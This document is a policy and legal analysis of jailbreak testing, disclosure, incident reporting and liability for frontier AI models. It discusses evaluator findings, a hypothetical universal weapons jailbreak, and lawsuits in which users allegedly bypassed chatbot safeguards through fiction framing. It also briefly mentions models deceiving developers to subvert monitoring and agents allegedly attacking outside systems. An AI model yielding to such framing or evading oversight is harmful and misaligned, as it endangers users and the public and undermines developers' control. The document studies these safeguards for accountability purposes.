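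*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with others from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the reporting is, not the models themselves. Less formal reviewers also read the cards closely. Four days after OpenAI's card came out, Mowshowitz (2026) published *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a long commentary with a section on jailbreak robustness. Readers like these can notice a missing number or an unannounced change to a test, but they can't discover that a reported number is wrong.

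Companies have started to write documents specifically for regulators. Anthropic uses a "Frontier Compliance Framework" for both California's act and the EU Code. Researchers studying compliance with state law would need internal records to compare a framework like this with what the company did. Illinois's auditors will have access to such records from 2028. Ziosi and the other contributors to the Carnegie report think California must also strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", because a trust-and-verify approach requires people who are able to verify.

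### Outside evaluators

SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra shows that an outside evaluator can examine each layer of a model's safeguards separately. OpenAI gave it several versions of the model: one with the biology filters off, one with neither filters nor trained refusals, and some with full production safeguards. With the filters off, an early version rarely refused requests about evading biosecurity screening, although previous models had refused them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every one.

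Testing only the finished service would have missed this weakness, because the filters had blocked the requests throughout. The weakness still mattered because no other safeguard would have stopped a jailbreak that got past the filters. The repair may be narrower than it looks, because OpenAI knew which test the model had failed, and a perfect score on that test doesn't show how the model handles other requests of that kind.

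SecureBio had access from 26 October, reported its first findings four days later, received the updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. SecureBio therefore had 15 weekdays, compared with the 20 or more that the EU's Code of Practice considers appropriate for most tests, and only about a week with the versions meant for launch. Fifteen days may have been enough to run existing benchmarks, but it is a short time to invent new attacks.

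The Code normally requires outside evaluators, who must be properly qualified under Appendix 3.5. A signatory may go without them if it searched early and found nobody suitable, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is reasonable for a small company in a specialised field. A large developer that used it would have to explain why its competitors found testers.

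Measure 3.5 adds protection for evaluators after a model's release. Signatories must give an adequate number of them free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and may not train on their tests without permission. They also promise not to retaliate through legal action, such as suing, or technical measures, such as closing an account. In return, evaluators must follow the signatory's published procedure for disclosing weaknesses and must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat.

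That procedure may delay publication by at most 30 business days (about six weeks) after the signatory learns of the finding. Anthropic needed less than three weeks to build and deploy its new classifier in June, so six weeks should often be enough. A signatory may take longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase systemic risk. A universal jailbreak that still works would probably qualify, so the time limit is weakest for the most serious findings.

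Government institutes have an advantage over private evaluators because they don't depend on the developer for income, but they still depend on it for access. Anthropic has promised US government testers early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, help from its staff, and notice of significant jailbreaks. These commitments are voluntary, as is the access that developers give Britain's AI Security Institute. A government could reduce this dependence by making access a legal duty, but it would still need staff skilled enough to use that access.

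### Bug bounties and uninvited testers

After the June dispute, Anthropic opened a programme for people who find cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. It runs on HackerOne, a platform through which companies receive reports of security flaws. Anthropic also announced a team to watch the main reporting channels day and night. Programmes like this reach people a developer would not think of hiring, but they cover only what the developer has asked about. A researcher who wants to test whether Fable 5 encourages eating disorders, for example, would not be covered by this programme and would need to get permission some other way.

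Suppliers' terms forbid unauthorised jailbreaking, so the most immediate risk to an uninvited tester is losing access. Suppose a university researcher finds that a chatbot gives self-harm advice to users who pose as novelists, and runs 2,000 conversations to measure how often this happens. The developer's monitoring may not distinguish these conversations from abuse, and the developer could close the researcher's account halfway through the study, along with the accounts of colleagues who use the service for ordinary work.

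Criminal liability is less likely but harder to rule out. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to gain access to programs or data knowing that the access is unauthorised, and the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has a similar prohibition. Legislators wrote both with intruders in mind. A researcher with a valid account who types unusual requests has a good argument that the access was authorised and only the use broke the rules. In 2021 the US Supreme Court read the American law narrowly, holding that people who misuse information they are entitled to see do not exceed authorised access. The argument weakens if the jailbreak makes an AI agent open other people's files.

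Proposals for a "safe harbour" usually ask the developer to promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow a disclosure policy, and not to suspend their accounts, or at least to offer an independent appeal. The second promise is harder because a criminal can claim to be a researcher. Requiring researchers to register beforehand would help, provided somebody other than the developer could approve them, since the developer could otherwise exclude its critics. Under Measure 3.5 of the Code, signatories make something close to both promises, but only to evaluators they have selected.

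A developer's permission doesn't protect testers when the output itself is illegal. In Britain, making or possessing an indecent image of a child is a crime even if a computer generated it, so a tester who jailbreaks an image generator into producing one may commit an offence. Testers have therefore had to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether the model refuses the request. In November 2025 the British government proposed changing the law so that ministers could authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test models for such material. Limiting the exemption to authorised testers makes sense, because few people want a general exemption that anybody caught with the images could invoke, but it would exclude independent researchers who have no authorisation.

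### How much should developers publish?

Outsiders need details to check a claim about jailbreak resistance, but some of those details also help attackers. Publishing the full text of a working attack probably does more harm than good, while publishing only "our safeguards performed well" gives nobody a reason to believe it. OpenAI's safety overview for Astra is closer to the second when it cites "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing" as grounds for calling the model significantly more robust. The company's refusal rate for cyber jailbreaks is more useful, and a percentage or a number of testing hours gives attackers little help.

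Rules about what counts as a success are more sensitive than such figures because they show where the filters' boundaries lie. Anthropic still published its boundaries for cyber requests, with long lists of what it intends to block and allow. Researchers can now tell whether they have found a real failure, and defenders know which work the model should help with. Attackers could have learned much of this by testing which requests the filters blocked.

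Transcripts of successful attacks are the hardest records to disclose. They would let outsiders judge whether Anthropic was right about the 11 candidate breaks, but they might also show criminals how to assemble an exploit. A developer could give them to a regulator or an independent reviewer, who would publish a verdict without the method. Anthropic already publishes a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026), with a section on what it leaves out. For jailbreaks, the verdict matters more than the redacted text, and it would be more credible if it came from someone Anthropic had not hired.

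Secrecy is also more justified before a repair than after it. Anthropic's severity scale reflects this by giving a jailbreak zero for discoverability if a trusted researcher keeps it confidential, and the full score if it is already public. A researcher who publishes too early therefore raises the jailbreak's severity rating. But a developer that sets no date for disclosure can keep the rating low by never letting anyone publish. The Code's limit of 30 business days is a fair compromise for ordinary findings. If the developer can't fix a jailbreak in that time, it could at least publish the date of the report, the model affected and the kind of harm, so that customers know the weakness exists.

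## What follows when a safeguard fails?

A developer that learns of a serious jailbreak may have to reassess its model under the EU's Code of Practice, but may have no duty to report the jailbreak in California or New York. In all three places, the duty to report an incident normally begins only after someone has been harmed.

Suppose Alder, the developer that makes specific promises in the earlier example, has signed the Code and releases a new model on 1 February 2027. Outside testers have spent the promised 40 hours attacking the model and found no universal jailbreak. On 15 February, a researcher sends Alder a universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to most requests about chemical and biological weapons, even with every production filter on. Nobody knows of any harm.

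### Before anyone is hurt

Under the Code, Alder has to consider whether its reasons for releasing the model still hold. The AI Office may not have seen the test results that support those reasons, because only ten of the 15 business days allowed for a late Model Report have passed. If the report is unfinished, Alder should include the jailbreak in it as a known limitation of its safeguards.

If Alder has already delivered the report, it must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the jailbreak materially undermines Alder's case for accepting the risk. Suppose that case relied on universal jailbreaks being slow to find. Alder can argue that little has changed if the researcher is a specialist who needed 300 hours and has told nobody else, but not if the researcher is a student who found the jailbreak in an afternoon.

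A near miss can also require an update. Samwald and colleagues define a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". A researcher's careful experiment probably doesn't qualify, but if Alder finds in its logs that a stranger used the same method a week earlier and received usable instructions, that probably does. Alder should therefore search its logs before deciding that the report can stay as it is.

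If the risk is no longer acceptable, Alder must reduce it, and restrict or withdraw the model if necessary. It might block the researcher's method, test variations of it, and limit advanced biology questions to vetted users in the meantime. The Code sets no fixed deadline for the repair. Alder must send the AI Office the updated report within five business days after the report is "confirmed". This means approved under Alder's own procedures, so the company has some control over when the five days begin.

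California and New York require less at this stage. The New York State Legislature recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or modification of them, that results in death or injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially greater catastrophic risk

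The researcher's jailbreak fits none of these, because it has hurt nobody and the researcher, not the model, got round the controls. California's definition covers the same four events, so Alder has nothing to report in either state. The researcher could write to the New York office that will administer the act, which must accept reports from the public but doesn't have to review them.

Alder must still follow its own framework. If it promised in that framework to fix universal jailbreaks within 30 days of learning about them, missing that deadline is a violation even if nobody is hurt. Its system card can still truthfully state that testers found no universal jailbreak in 40 hours. But if Alder tells customers on 20 February that none exists, the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith is unlikely to protect it.

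A law could require companies to report universal jailbreaks for weapons even when no harm has occurred. These are rare enough to justify a report, and a regulator can do most when it learns of one before an attack. There is a reasonable case for requiring reports of other jailbreaks only after they cause harm, because people find them constantly, most give an attacker little, and a small state office could not assess them all.

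### After an injury

Now suppose a man uses the jailbreak on 25 February to get instructions for making a toxin, and poisons a woman with it on 1 March. She becomes seriously ill. On 8 March, the police tell Alder they have found the conversation on the man's laptop.

Under the Code, this is a serious incident. The time limit for reporting it depends on the type of harm and runs from the day Alder first knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. Alder has 15 days, until 23 March, to send the AI Office an initial report. If the woman had died before 8 March, Alder would have 10 days, until 18 March.

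The testing duty in Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers only systemic risks, but a signatory to the Code of Practice must report even a single death that its model indirectly led to.

In California and New York, Alder probably has nothing to report even after the poisoning. The relevant category is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and one poisoning is far below the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A prosecutor could argue that "harm" includes a smaller injury from an attack that might have killed hundreds, because that category doesn't repeat the number. The more natural reading is that the catastrophe itself has to happen. A cautious company would report the poisoning anyway, particularly because New York exempts these reports from its public records law.

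If the man had injured 60 people, both states would require the developer to report the incident. New York gives the developer 72 hours after it determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe one has. California gives it 15 days after discovering the incident. In both states, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

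| What has happened | EU Code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreak, no known harm | No incident report, but possibly a new assessment and an updated Model Report | No report | No report |
| One person seriously ill | 15 days | Probably no report | Probably no report |
| One person dead | 10 days | Probably no report | Probably no report |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No report, unless it meets the definition of a critical safety incident | The same as California |
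| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The same as for a breach | The same as for a breach |
| Weapons attack that seriously injures more than 50 people | 15 days, or 10 if anyone dies | 15 days | 72 hours |
| The same attack, with an imminent risk of more deaths | No shorter limit | 24 hours | 24 hours |

The 24-hour rule applies only after a critical safety incident. If Alder learns from its logs that a user has working instructions and a target, but nobody is hurt yet, neither act sets a deadline for warning the police. Other laws might, but Alder should call the police even if they don't.

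The Code also requires Alder to explain how its safeguards failed, but not in the initial report, which covers the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the model's involvement and the company's response. The analysis of causes comes later and must include "the inputs used and any failures or circumventions" of safeguards. Alder must send intermediate reports at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The AI Office could therefore wait months for a full explanation of the jailbreak.

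New York and California both require the developer to give the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. A developer could comply without explaining how the user got past the filters, which would make it hard for either state to warn other developers whose models have the same weakness.

Alder can explain the failure only if it kept the evidence. Samwald and colleagues warn that relevant information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of an incident, so signatories have to set up their record-keeping before an incident occurs. The Code requires them to keep incident documentation for at least five years. It states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make lawyers less reluctant to approve a report.

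### Penalties

If Alder fails to report a serious incident, the European Commission can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching Article 55. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and California's is $1 million per violation. The state penalties cover late or missing incident reports, false statements, missing documents and failures to follow a framework.

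For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, the European maximum would be $300 million. New York's maximum for a first violation would be less than the company's revenue for one hour. New York also requires smaller frontier developers to report incidents, but the act's penalty for failing to report applies only to large developers.

The poisoned woman can't sue Alder under New York's act, because it creates no private right of action. The act also leaves large developers free to argue that someone else, usually the user in a jailbreak case, was responsible for the harm. But it preserves rights under other laws, and claims under those laws could cost Alder far more than the state penalties.

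### Government action over evaded safeguards

The most forceful government response to a jailbreak so far, the US export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, didn't depend on an AI safety law.

State attorneys general have turned to consumer protection law, which prohibits businesses from misleading their customers. Unlike the frontier laws, it doesn't require a catastrophe. On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI in separate but coordinated cases. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the main allegation is that the company made unfounded safety claims, particularly to parents. The complaints also allege that some of its guardrails are easy to circumvent and that it released models without sufficient safety testing.

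The eight states suing OpenAI want court orders that would make it change ChatGPT and strengthen its protections, along with civil penalties and damages, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI responded that it had introduced parental controls, break reminders and protections suited to a user's age. Florida had brought a similar case in June. The allegations in both cases remain unproven.

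In a consumer protection case, an evaded safeguard is evidence that a claim about safety was misleading. Suppose a company tells parents that its chatbot protects teenagers from advice on self-harm, but its own tests show that half of them can get such advice by claiming to be writing a story. A state could rely on those tests without proving that the company built the safeguard carelessly. The company could reply that it had disclosed the limits of its protections, or that a word like "trustworthy" is too vague to mislead anyone. The vagueness argument would not work for a specific promise, so consumer law, like the frontier laws, gives companies a reason to promise less.

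California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November. KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports allegations that OpenAI made deceptive safety claims and developed models that could endanger the public. A public nuisance is, roughly, an unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares, such as public safety.

Four advocacy groups have also sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX for unfair competition. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens by alleging that AI agents attacked outside systems without human direction. Those incidents did not begin with jailbreaks, so a ruling on them might do little to clarify a developer's responsibility when a user evades its safeguards.

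### *Raine v. OpenAI*

The best-known case in which a developer has blamed a user for evading its safeguards is the lawsuit that Adam Raine's parents filed against OpenAI in August 2025. Raine, a 16-year-old from California, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents allege that the chatbot gave him information about methods, helped him write a note and discouraged him from turning to his family. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring repeatedly flagged his messages and that the company did nothing. The *First Amended Complaint* contains claims for defective design, failure to warn, negligence, unfair competition and wrongful death.

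OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death and argues in its court filing that the harm may have resulted from his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause*, drawing on NBC News, lists his alleged violations as using ChatGPT without a parent's permission, using it for self-harm, and bypassing its safety measures. OpenAI says he got past ChatGPT's warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as creating a fictional character.

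OpenAI also argues that Adam had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, Claims Journal (2025) reports. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company objects that the original complaint quoted selectively from his chats. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act".

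The misuse argument looks weak. In California, misuse is a defence to a product liability claim only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. Pretending that a question is for a story is one of the oldest and simplest ways to jailbreak a chatbot, and a teenager can do it without technical skill. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its safeguards can "degrade" in long exchanges, according to the legal newspaper Daily Journal. This disclosure was useful to the public, but the family can cite it as evidence that OpenAI knew of the weakness.

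OpenAI's causation argument is harder to answer, because a jury would have to decide how much the chatbot contributed to the death of someone who was already at serious risk. The 100 referrals could help either side, since they are evidence both that the safeguard often worked and that the system repeatedly detected the danger but continued the conversation. If the jury finds both sides at fault, it can reduce the damages instead of rejecting the claim.

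*Raine* is still pending. A California court coordinated 12 lawsuits against OpenAI in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The court's coordination order, *Order Re* (2026), lists *Raine*. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the number had risen to 33 by 1 December. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published the same day, describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

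An earlier case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, offers limited guidance. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed claims of defective design and failure to warn to proceed, but did not decide whether a chatbot is a "product". The parties settled before the court reached the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*.

### Would Alder's test records help it?

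The poisoned woman never used Alder's model, so Alder can't accuse her of misusing it and would instead blame the poisoner. OpenAI is making a related argument in a case over a mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack. The woman's lawyers would reply that Alder could foresee the poisoning because it built its filters to stop exactly this kind of crime.

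To prove negligence, she would have to show that Alder failed to take reasonable care and that this failure contributed to her injury. The record of the 40 hours of testing would help Alder, especially if it covers the testers' skill, the filters in use and the methods they tried. A record containing only "safeguards tested, passed" would help much less. If the testers had found the jailbreak and Alder had released the model anyway, their report would probably be the most damaging document in the case.

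Alder's response to the researcher may matter more than the original test. Alder received the jailbreak on 15 February, and the man used it ten days later. Alder could argue that ten days was not an unreasonable time for a proper repair, since Anthropic took most of June to build and deploy a new classifier. The woman could answer that Alder could have blocked risky biology questions within hours while it worked on the repair. Dated records of what Alder knew and what it tried each day would help considerably to settle this dispute.

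Skipping tests to avoid creating damaging records would be a poor strategy. The woman could hire an expert to attack the same model, and if the expert found the jailbreak in an afternoon, a jury might conclude that a reasonable developer would have found it too. A company might run its tests through its lawyers to keep the results confidential, but that doesn't remove its duties to give results to regulators.

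Alder has less reason to worry that improving its filters after the attack will be used against it in court. In California, plaintiffs can't use a later repair to prove negligence, although courts there have allowed such evidence in strict liability cases, where the plaintiff has to prove a defect but not negligence.

### The EU's new product liability rules

If the woman lives in France, she may have a simpler claim. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so it would apply to Alder's February model but not to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, unless a later substantial modification made Astra a new product.

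She would have to prove that the model was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that Alder was careless. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It doesn't compensate a company for lost business, so a bank embarrassed by its chatbot would have to rely on its contract.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Nobody is entitled to expect a model that resists every jailbreak, so one successful jailbreak wouldn't be enough to prove a defect. The woman could compare Alder's model with competing models. If Alder's were far cheaper to jailbreak, a court might well find it defective. FAR.AI's cost estimates show how large such a gap can be. In most EU countries, Alder could escape liability if scientific knowledge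 at the time made the defect impossible to discover, but that would be hard to argue when one researcher found the jailbreak within two weeks.

The poisoner's crime would not reduce what Alder owes the victim. Under the directive, a manufacturer remains fully liable to the victim when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. The recitals give the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity weakness. A court may reduce the compensation if the victim's own fault contributed to the damage, as OpenAI alleges in *Raine*.

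Alder's best defence may be that the man suffered no harm and that the woman was harmed by information rather than software. The recitals exclude information as such, including the content of digital files, from the definition of a product. The woman would answer that the defective product was the service whose filters failed, and that the instructions were only the result. Her answer seems stronger because Alder designed the filters to control what the software produced, but courts will have to decide.

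To help her prove this, a court can order Alder to disclose relevant records, while protecting trade secrets, if she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible. The records could include the jailbreak tests Alder documented for the Code, the researcher's report and its repair log. If Alder refuses to hand them over, the court must presume that the model was defective unless Alder proves otherwise.
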